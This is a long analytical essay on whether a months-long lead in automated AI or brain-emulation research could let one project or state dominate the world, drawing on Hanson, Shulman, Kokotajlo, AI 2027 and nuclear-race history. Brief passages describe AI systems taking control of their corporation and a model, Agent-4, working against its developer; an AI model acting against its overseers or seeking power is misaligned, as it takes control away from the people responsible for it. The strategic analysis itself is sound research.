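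If the lag in Bostrom's example is six months, a ceiling at ten times the crossover level would limit the gap to 3.9, one at 100 times would limit it to 27, and one at 1,000 times would limit it to 261. In each case, A would be alone at the ceiling for six months. Evidence of rapid acceleration is therefore weak evidence for a decisive advantage unless software also has a lot of room to improve.

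A could get past a software ceiling with better chips or more of them, but this would be slower. Chan and colleagues observe that an AI company can use improved software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. If A reached the limit of its software and then began building a chip factory, B would probably reach the same limit long before the factory opened. A would keep an advantage only if it started with more computers, or if its superior AI greatly shortened construction.

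## How much could emulated or artificial researchers speed up progress?

The acceleration factor determines how many years of ordinary progress a six-month lead represents. A project that replaces its human researchers with software could raise this factor by making the software researchers think faster, running more of them, or running better ones.

### Faster, more numerous or better researchers

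As Salamon (2011) points out, software minds can think more quickly on faster hardware, while human brains run at a fixed speed. Copying a mind adds workers but doesn't make any of them faster, and this matters in research. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, Sandberg (2010) doubts that 10,000 people could achieve as much in one year as 1,000 people could in ten. Researchers often have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next, and some insights don't come sooner when more people look for them.

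In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) assume that 100 times as much research effort in parallel would speed up research only about 30 times, partly because researchers would duplicate one another's work. By the same rule, ten times as many researchers would speed it up 5.6 times. If the original researchers instead did everything ten times faster, research would speed up ten times.

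The value of better researchers is harder to estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. They also mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. A project with brain emulation could scan an exceptional researcher and run thousands of copies, but it would have to alter the emulation to get a researcher better than the best human.

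*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* combines all three effects for AI. It uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that if better software made a project's computers a million times as effective, the project might run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. A workforce of 30,000 artificial researchers at 30 times human speed would then become 30 million at 120 times human speed. Their total thinking time would rise from the equivalent of 900,000 people's to that of 3.6 billion, not counting any improvement in quality.

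### Hanson's race to build the first emulation

In *Emulations Go Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) used brain emulation to test the idea of a "foom", slang for sudden runaway growth in machine intelligence. While an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs a trillion dollars, he expects nobody with that much money to believe in it. In his scenario, dozens of groups try once the cost falls below a billion. Most fail within a decade, and others learn from their mistakes. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, though perhaps too expensive to be useful.

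News of this success would attract enormous investment. Rivals that had chosen a different method would have to retool, but Hanson can't imagine many different methods, so he doubts the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expects it to easily cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, mostly through many small improvements, but then further savings would quickly become hard to find.

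The leader would start selling emulations when they cost much less than the people they could replace. Selling would risk more leaks, but Hanson thinks the leader could not resist the revenue. Buyers and regulators might take months or years to accept the product, and the first group to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one or to make one very cheap. Hanson concludes that, without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, the leader could become very rich but could hardly take over the world. He allows that a leading nation might dominate as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

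The short lead by itself does little to support this conclusion, because one year at 100 times the ordinary pace would bring a century of progress. The conclusion depends more on leaks and on Hanson's expectation that the easy gains would run out. If the leader cut its costs a thousandfold in the first year, then by the day a rival completed its first emulation, the leader could run 1,000 for the original price of one. But if further savings were hard to find, the rival could make the same cuts a year later and end up only slightly behind.

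Shulman replied that Hanson had underestimated what the first project could do with copies. It could scan experts who shared an ideology, replacing thousands of experts for hire with millions of workers who had the same aims. He asked Hanson to imagine emulations that studied for a hundred subjective years in eight hours, then split into a million copies that ran at 1,000 times human speed and spent a month designing a superhuman AI. The studying would require running at about 110,000 times human speed, and the month's work would amount to more than 80 million researcher-years.

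Hanson doubted that the copies would cooperate so well, because twins fight and people who share an ideology split into factions. He also thought a for-profit project would choose people for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty. Shulman answered that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private firm. A state could scan only loyal people, test the copies, and restore an earlier saved version whenever their values changed. Shulman's reply is strongest for a state that has prepared for emulation in advance. A company that achieved emulation first would have to choose and test its people while its rivals were catching up.

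Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was debating AI with Hanson at the time, doubted that programmers could make an early emulation thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it worked. He thought that anyone who understood it that well could also upgrade the emulated minds. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably reproduce far more detail than necessary, so programmers could make it much more efficient by leaving some out. Bostrom also expects improvement to become easier once the first emulation works, because the remaining work would be mostly on software. Both Hanson's and Bostrom's arguments make it plausible that progress would surge just after the first emulation, when a six-month lead would help most.

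### Why the change may depend on spare hardware

The size of that burst would depend on how many emulations or AIs the leader could afford to run. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examine a popular prediction that cheap hardware as powerful as a human brain would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. In his summary of their talk, Sandberg describes the link between hardware and AI performance as real but weak in many fields. Since 1970, computing power had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much.

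If hardware is the last obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They won't be able to run many extra copies, and at first the AI workforce will grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they succeed, there will be a "hardware overhang", meaning much more computing power than one human-level AI needs. Developers can then immediately run many copies, or a few very fast ones.

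Suppose the price of computing power halves every two years. If the software for an artificial researcher arrives in the year a project can first afford to run one copy, the project starts with one. If it arrives ten years later, the same budget pays for 32 copies, and after twenty years it pays for about 1,000. Sandberg therefore expects an early breakthrough to bring gradual change and a late one to bring sudden change. He finds it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth transition.

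The same argument applies to emulation. If neuroscience holds the technology back while computers keep improving, the first working emulation will have spare hardware to run on. If computing power is the last obstacle, the first emulation may be slow and very expensive. Sandberg suggests that faster progress in scanning and neuroscience now could make a gradual transition more likely.

A hardware overhang would greatly accelerate the leader's progress almost at once, but rivals would probably have spare hardware too. If one missing idea had held everyone back, a rival that learned it could speed up just as suddenly. If hardware were scarce, the leader would gain less from being first, but a rival would need to obtain both the idea and the computers.

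Current AI methods make an early breakthrough less gradual than Sandberg expected, even if hardware was the last obstacle. Developers use far more computing power to train a language model than to run one copy, so a project with barely enough computers to train a model might still have enough to run thousands of copies when it finished.

### How slow steps limit the overall speed

Even an enormous workforce can be held up by a small amount of work that stays slow. Let s be the share of research time spent on work that nobody can accelerate, and let everything else run k times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes s years for the slow work and (1 − s)/k years for the rest. The acceleration factor is therefore:

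**acceleration factor = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)**

Computer scientists use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much extra processors will speed up a program. If 10% of the work stays slow (s) and the rest goes 100 times as fast (k), a year of research takes about 40 days, with about 37 spent on the slow work. Research is then about nine times as fast. The table shows how many years of ordinary progress a lasting six-month lead would be worth.

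| Share of the work that stays slow | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest runs 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1% | 4.6 years | 25 years | 45 years |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 5.0 years |
| 30% | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

The acceleration factor can't exceed 1/s, however fast the rest of the work becomes. With a slow share s of 10%, increasing the speed of everything else from 100 to 1,000 times adds less than five months to the value of the lead. Keeping the speed at 100 times but halving the amount of slow work would make the lead worth 8.5 years. A leader whose researchers are already very fast should therefore look for ways around its slow steps.

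Physical experiments slow research because cells take time to grow and drug trials take time to show results. Institutions can slow it too. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, perhaps because the regulator's rules require at least 15 days' notice. A project that could otherwise work 100 times faster would lose more than eight years of ordinary progress during a month's wait. Managers may also insist on checking an AI's work before they let it start an expensive experiment.

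AI research needs few laboratories, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list several other possible bottlenecks. AI systems may lack the judgement to do every part of the research. Developers may run short of high-quality data, or of computing power for training models, running experiments and running the AI researchers themselves. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether a lack of computing power for experiments would hold back progress, a question on which Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two models. It argues that there is a good chance a shortage of computing power won't slow a software explosion until its late stages. If so, s would start small and grow, and the leader would get most of its acceleration early.

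The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the slow and fast work happen one after the other, whereas a project could run some experiments while its researchers worked on something else. It also treats s as fixed, although a project with plenty of artificial researchers would reorganise its work to wait less. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such a project could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choosing the most useful experiments and studying the results.

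### The case for a century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems can collectively do about as much research as people. Progress would then be at least ten times faster on average, so a six-month lead would be worth five years or more of progress at the earlier rate.

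One argument compares how fast human and AI research effort grow. The number of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year. AI developers were making models about ten times more efficient to run each year, and increasing the computing power available to run them by about 2.5 times. Together these trends would let them run 25 times as many copies each year. When AI research effort first matched the human effort, the total would only double, but at that rate the AI effort would be 25 times the human effort a year later.

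In their slowest scenario, AI reaches this point when developers can no longer make training runs larger, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold each year, or about ten millionfold in a decade. (A later passage gives ten billionfold, which is inconsistent with fivefold annual growth.) They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of ordinary progress in the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find as a field advances.

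Fitting a century of progress into a decade would need much less, about a thousandfold growth in research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this to ten thousandfold to allow for laboratories and experiments, which still leaves a large margin. However, the margin depends on how well the researchers can divide up their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with a less favourable model, in which researchers first do the tasks that are easiest to share and are left with tasks they must do in sequence. In that model, ten million times the effort speeds up progress only about 13 times, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. They accept that a tenfold acceleration then no longer clearly follows.

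Their main reply to the problem of experiments is that progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance enough to make up for slow progress in drug development or particle physics. This is a good reply when estimating how much technology the world would gain, but a weaker one for a project seeking military superiority, because a century of progress in mathematics might not produce the particular advance the project needs.

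Their estimate also covers all the world's AI systems together. With their discount for duplicated work, a project with a tenth of the total research effort, working alone, would advance only 18% as fast as the whole world combined. But a project whose research effort grew at their rates would have 2.2 to 5 times the effort of a rival six months behind, so it would be working faster than the rival as well as starting earlier, at least until the slow steps in its research held it back.

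MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by imagining the twentieth century compressed into a decade. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. A country that discovered fission six months before its rival would have been almost ready to test a bomb by the time the rival learned that fission was possible. The comparison favors the leader because it assumes that factories and experiments also speed up tenfold, which artificial researchers might not be able to achieve.

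### Evidence from 2026

AI systems already do a large part of the programming at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how engineers went from writing code themselves, to using chatbots for short pieces of it, to using agents that can write and edit entire files. Citing the company's account, *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that the AI system Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before a preview of its coding agent came out, and that each person now produces eight times as much code.

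Both figures are Anthropic's own, and neither measures how much research has sped up. An agent may write longer code than a person would for the same job, and researchers also have to choose questions, run experiments and interpret the results. If programming took 30% of research time and became eight times as fast, and nothing else changed, research as a whole would be only 36% faster.

An experiment by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, comes closer to measuring research itself. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, people spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then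 gave six AI models the same task and up to $10,000 each to spend, but they made only small contributions.

METR considers its estimate of the human effort very uncertain. The test was hard because the agents started from code that people had already optimised heavily, but a leader in AI research would also be working at the limit of what anyone knew how to do. The contest also gives some support to Hanson's view of how software improves, because the thirty-threefold gain came from a long series of small improvements averaging only about 4% each.

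Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They note that many observers see AI agents contributing independently to frontier research, but only by picking the low-hanging fruit. If agents could make only the easy improvements, a leader might get a burst of progress from each new generation of agents and then return to nearly its old pace. Agents that could make harder improvements each year would speed up the leader's progress for longer.

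Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that for that to happen, each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They conclude that AI progress is probably not driving its own acceleration at present, but that the effect has been growing and could soon pass the threshold.

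An effect below the threshold could still considerably speed up a leader's progress. If each point raised productivity by 9%, a gain of eight points would double it. But to keep accelerating, the leader would need a growing supply of computers or researchers, which its rivals could also compete for. Above the threshold, it could keep accelerating through software alone.

Outsiders might not be able to tell which of these was happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar threshold by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In this model, AI can improve rapidly without crossing the threshold because researchers are very productive, and it can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible. A rival that waited for clear signs of acceleration might therefore respond too late.

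The estimate of 9% is weak evidence. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the paper's calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think AI companies could release much more data. In the paper, they ask for data on how fast companies are improving their algorithms, how they divide their research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce.

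## Does faster progress shorten the lead a project needs?

A short lead might also matter if AI sped up every project at once. In his 2019 essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's prediction of an Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. People often cited Christiano when arguing that no single project could dominate. They expected growth to be continuous and spread across many projects, which would trade with and steal from one another, and they expected coalitions to form against any front-runner. Kokotajlo still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

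He withdrew a key step of this argument in January 2021. Faster progress may shorten the lead a project needs, but it can shorten the project's actual lead by just as much.

### The original argument

Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. No state ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries, so the great powers kept one another in check. This history is the basis for his view that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if progress were faster. He thinks a well-funded technology project is often about a year ahead of the next one, a lead within that range.

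*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds a historical reason to think that the required lead shrinks as progress speeds up. For much of history, when technology changed slowly, a 30-year lead was probably not enough for domination, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was. This doesn't show that the lead shrinks in proportion to the acceleration. If progress became ten times faster but armies still took years to build and deploy what researchers had invented in months, the required lead would shrink by less than a factor of ten.

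### Leading without out-inventing the world

Some of the people Kokotajlo argued with thought that a project could pull ahead of everyone only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a toy model in which each project produces innovations at its own rate and decides whether to make each one public or keep it private. A project can use all the public innovations and its own private ones, but not other projects' private ones.

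Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, and the leader has 50 private ones while its nearest rival has 30. The leader can use 1,050 and the rival 1,030. Other projects may together hold hundreds more, but no single project can use them all. The leader therefore has the most to work with, even though it produces only a small part of the world's innovations. If it adds to its private stock slightly faster than the rival, the gap widens. It widens faster if having more innovations helps a project find new ones.

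The rivals could pool their private innovations. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few gifted people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Can the leader keep its secrets?

The model works only if private innovations stay private. Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common, even if technology advances 10 to 100 times faster. He reasons that the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments, and would use much the same internet. He isn't very confident, since AI could make spying either easier or harder. But he notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

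This would help the leader because secrets are easier to keep for a shorter time. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a project's secrets get out. The chance of keeping them is about 1 in 800 for 30 years, 51% for three years, and 94% for 0.3 years. Kokotajlo uses similar reasoning to explain why no country came to dominate by hoarding technology during the Industrial Revolution. As he recalls, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Secrets are much harder to keep across a whole economy for several decades than within one company for a few years.

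The calculation leaves out how much a single leak would reveal. A project working 100 times faster would have far more to lose in one theft, which might be enough for a rival to catch up.

A leader might also have to sell its technology to pay for its research. Kokotajlo doubts that the pressure to sell would grow in proportion to the speed of progress. AI companies have already gone years without a profit, and DeepMind was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thinks investors, a parent company or a government could support the leader for about five years. But these examples come from an economy growing at an ordinary rate. If AI made the economy grow much faster, rivals that sold their technology might soon have more to spend than the leader's backers.

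Kokotajlo did allow for some loss of lead. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", and the first is a year ahead of the next. Spying, sales and leaks halve its lead by the middle of the takeoff, but each remaining month brings much more progress than before. He had not allowed for the acceleration itself shortening the lead.

### A lead in ideas is not a lead in months

In his review, Kokotajlo explains that he had confused the number of ideas a project has hoarded with the time a rival would need to match them. The two are related as follows:

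**clock-time lead = ideas the rival lacks / ideas the rival gains per year**

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 ideas a year, it is 12 months behind. If progress speeds up and the rival gains 1,000 a year, the same 100-idea gap puts it only 1.2 months behind. The lead shrinks by nearly 11 months even if no one leaks, steals or sells the leader's ideas.

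The table adds the lead that Kokotajlo thinks would be enough for domination.

| Speed of progress | Ideas the rival gains per year | Lead from 100 hoarded ideas | Lead required | Ideas in the required lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 12 months | 30 years | 3,000 |
| 10 times faster | 1,000 | 1.2 months | 3 years | 3,000 |
| 100 times faster | 10,000 | 4 days | 0.3 years | 3,000 |

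The leader's hoard is one-thirtieth of what it needs at every speed of progress. The project is therefore no closer to dominating a world in which a lead of 0.3 years is enough than one in which it needs 30 years, even though the first sounds much easier.

The leading project's position would improve if its hoard of ideas grew as progress sped up. In Kokotajlo's analogy, two cars on a motorway stay three seconds apart because each accelerates under its own power. The equivalent in research is two projects that hoard all their ideas and follow the same path. If the second project stays six months behind while progress becomes 100 times faster, the gap between them grows from 50 ideas to 5,000, more than the 3,000 in the table. If progress becomes only ten times faster, the gap grows to 500 ideas, far short of the 3,000.

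### When most progress is public

Real projects learn a great deal from one another. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. He compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the first car's acceleration. The leader's advantage in ideas still grows slightly, because it has more ideas to build on, but its lead in time shrinks greatly.

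His review gives no equation for this case, but an estimate follows from its rule that a project's progress is proportional to the ideas it can use. Let s be the share of the leader's new ideas that it discovers itself, and suppose the rival has nearly as many ideas and turns them into new ones at the same rate. If the stock of ideas grows at a constant percentage rate until progress is *a* times as fast, the leader's advantage in ideas grows by a factor of a^s and its clock-time lead shrinks by a factor of a^(1 − s). The table applies this to a lead that starts at six months, and gives the lead's value in years or months of progress at the original pace.

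| Share of new ideas discovered in-house | Lead after a tenfold acceleration | Value of that lead | Lead after a hundredfold acceleration | Value of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 5 years | 6 months | 50 years |
| 30% | 36 days | 1 year | 7 days | 2 years |
| 10% | 23 days | 8 months | 3 days | 10 months |

If 90% of progress is public, a hundredfold acceleration adds only about four months to the value of the lead. Kokotajlo likewise argues that if the leading project produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

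The result would be different if research were concentrated in one place. Kokotajlo thinks a single corporation that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the corporation hoarded all its ideas while everyone else published theirs. For every 100 ideas the world discovered, the corporation would have 30 that nobody else had. It would have 3,000 private ideas by the time the world had discovered 10,000, which would take a century at 100 ideas a year, or one year in a takeoff 100 times faster. A corporation doing 10% of the research would need three years of that takeoff to collect as many.

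These figures assume that rivals have no private research and don't rediscover the corporation's ideas. But they show why the leader's share of progress matters more than the overall speed, since a takeoff can last for years and still be concentrated in one company.

### What remains of the argument

Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are reasonably common, though he admits he has only thought about these points for a while and not investigated them in detail. But he withdrew his reason for expecting a project to keep such a lead for several years. He had thought that the factors that might lengthen a lead, such as attracting the best staff or lobbying for rules that slow competitors down, were slightly stronger than those that might shorten it, such as spying and lost sales. The lengthening factors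 now have to outweigh the automatic shrinkage too.

One reader replied that the essay's main claim still held, because a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but said the argument now pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is distributed, the more this shrinkage works against any one project. He didn't give a new estimate to replace his 30%. He was also puzzled that his model seemed to conflict with history, in which power has become more concentrated and rapid takeovers have happened many times.

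Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", called his model "a bit janky", and said there was probably a better way to do it. The table of required leads supports the reader's suggestion, because if the required time falls in exact proportion to the speed of progress, the required number of ideas stays the same. It would then be simpler to ask whether the leader has enough ideas that others lack. Kokotajlo said that data showing the required number of years falling in step with the rise in ideas per year would be a "super cool confirmation" of such a model, but he had no such data.

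Time would still matter even if a lead in ideas determined who was stronger. At 100 times the ordinary pace, a rival 3,000 ideas behind would reach the leader's present position in less than four months. The leader might be strong enough to win a war but have very little time to fight it before the rival matched its current weapons.

The discussion of the review also suggested that projects might hoard more than in earlier periods of rapid change, because spying and leaking depend on human relationships, which may not speed up as much as technology does. A project could therefore accumulate a larger hoard between leaks. Kokotajlo had this in mind in 2019 and still thinks it will be a factor, but he is unsure whether it can outweigh the shrinkage. He predicted only that a decisive strategic advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

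Counting ideas also treats them as equally valuable, though 100 improvements to a chatbot may be worth less in a war than one way to disable missiles. One reader distinguished a broad advantage, across many capabilities, from a tall one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. The reader expected uneven progress because projects would quickly find the easy improvements in one field and then slow down. Kokotajlo replied that these bursts of progress might average out across projects if taking over the world requires many capabilities. If one capability is enough, a project could gain a decisive advantage from a single burst even as its general lead shrank.

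Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed more about companies than about nations. Christiano thought that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He did not think the same of smaller entities such as corporations. Kokotajlo imagines a corporation capturing the American government, rather than fighting the United States, through lobbying and activism that its technology has made more effective. He thinks this would probably happen after the corporation's own AIs had taken control of the corporation.

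### Leads in AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-writers published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. Co-writer Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be, though particular details might be unlikely.

The scenario tracks leads in months alongside an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent on experiments but not for gains from using more computing power, which normally make up about half of AI progress. At a multiplier of 10, AI progress as a whole is therefore about five times as fast.

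OpenBrain's main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. The last column of the table shows DeepCent's lag multiplied by OpenBrain's multiplier at the time.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's lag | Value in ordinary algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 1.5 | 6 months | 9 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 months | 4 years 2 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | 2 months | 8 years 4 months |

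The figures for 2027 are too high because OpenBrain's multiplier was lower when it made some of this progress. In August, DeepCent's multiplier is 10, which OpenBrain had reached in June. OpenBrain therefore made the progress that separates them at 10 to 25 times the ordinary pace, so the two-month lag represents 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress. Even at 20 months, this shorter lag represents more than twice as much progress as the six-month lag did in 2026.

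DeepCent's lag is shorter partly because Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time, in February 2027. DeepCent still works at only half of OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has less computing power, so the two projects are not alike in the way Kokotajlo's identical cars are. If the multipliers stayed at 25 and 10, OpenBrain would gain another 15 months of ordinary progress on DeepCent every calendar month.

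OpenBrain's American competitors are about six months behind. In July they release systems close to the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. In August, American officials consider whether a six-month lead might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwarfare, a worry the scenario does not resolve.

In one of AI 2027's two endings, OpenBrain discovers that its newest model, Agent-4, has been working against the company. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, whose multiplier has reached 70, with a safer model whose multiplier is only 20, and by December 2027 DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain's lead was worth years of ordinary research, but it gave the company only about two months to be careful. Someone deciding whether to pause needs to know the lead in calendar time, because a rival that is also moving fast can cover years of progress in weeks.

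OpenBrain then gets ahead again because the American president forces its five closest domestic competitors to stop their projects and sell it most of their computing power, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. Spies could do less to remove this lead, because it depends on computing power rather than secrets.

A high multiplier does not increase the amount there is to discover. AI 2027 gives the example of a field in which ordinary researchers would reach diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI researchers would get there in 18 to 37 days. A six-month lead at that pace nominally equals 50 years of progress, but in this field it could never give more than ten years' progress.

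### How the scenario's pace compares with reality

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If progress continued at that rate, the transition from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

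The multiplier was further behind than most other measures. The scenario was written without knowledge of a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. That result led to a lower estimate for early 2025, and the new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as the old one for its beginning. One co-author explained on the website Second Thoughts that the low grade mostly reflected this correction to the starting level, not slower growth since.

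Leads were also shorter than predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors were three to nine months behind in late 2025, while AI Futures Project estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader doubted that any company was ahead overall, because different companies led in different areas.

In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median respondent thought AI had doubled their coding speed. According to AI Futures Project, this means AI sped up research as a whole by much less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. At that rate, a two-month lead in early 2026 was equivalent to less than four months of ordinary progress. For a two-month lead to be equivalent to 30 years of ordinary progress, progress would have to reach 180 times its normal speed, well above the range Kokotajlo took from Christiano,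 and the lead would have to stay at two months while progress accelerated.

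## How long do leads last before rivals catch up?

AI Futures Project's estimate of zero to two months is for leads among the top American companies. American leads over Chinese companies, and over models that anyone can download, have been longer. In the nuclear and space races of the twentieth century, the nearest rival took between a few months and four years to catch up.

### Leads in nuclear weapons and space

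*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) lists the years when the first five nuclear powers acquired three kinds of weapon, based on a longer comparison in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The table's last row gives the year each country first put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | United Kingdom | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
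| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1971 | 1965 | 1970 |

Some of these dates depend on definitions. The Soviet test of 1953 used fusion but got most of its energy from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955, so the American lead was one year or three, depending on which test counts. Britain bought its 1968 missiles from the United States rather than developing them. The shortest lead was in satellites. The United States launched Explorer 1 less than four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

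The nearest rival was never more than four years behind, but the last of the five countries took between 14 and 26 years to catch up with the first. A leader could therefore be decades ahead of most of the world and still have one rival close behind. A decisive strategic advantage has to hold against every rival, so it depends on how far the leader is ahead of the nearest one.

A lead in one technology also did not carry over to the next. France tested a fission bomb four years before China, but China had a fusion bomb a year before France and an intercontinental missile 14 years before France.

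### How the Soviet Union followed in four years

Spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to common estimates. Without it, the American lead in fission bombs might have been five or six years instead of four.

In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's atomic research at about the same time American scientists saw it. In March 1943 spies reported that nuclear reactors could produce plutonium, which is much easier to purify than the type of uranium needed for a bomb. Soviet scientists might otherwise not have learned this until August 1945, when the United States published an official account of its work.

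In October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union very detailed information about the plutonium bomb. The Soviets still needed almost four years to test one, in large part because they were short of uranium. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. The head of the Soviet programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year.

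Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was simply that a bomb was possible. A government that doubted this risked spending a fortune for nothing. The bombing of Hiroshima removed the doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. Rivals could also learn from secrecy itself. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals.

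Publishing a discovery did not always help rivals catch up. American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in a prominent journal. Soviet scientists noticed the article only three years later, after spies had drawn their attention to plutonium.

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British atomic bomb programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He expects ideas to leak at a similar rate from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos. If so, some of the best ideas of a project with a six-month lead could leak before the lead ended. But a follower may have the ideas for years before it has the weapon, as the Soviet Union did.

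### How far behind rivals are in AI

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and customers pay for access. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a rough guide to China's lag behind the United States. It is only rough because some Chinese companies keep models closed and some American companies release open ones.

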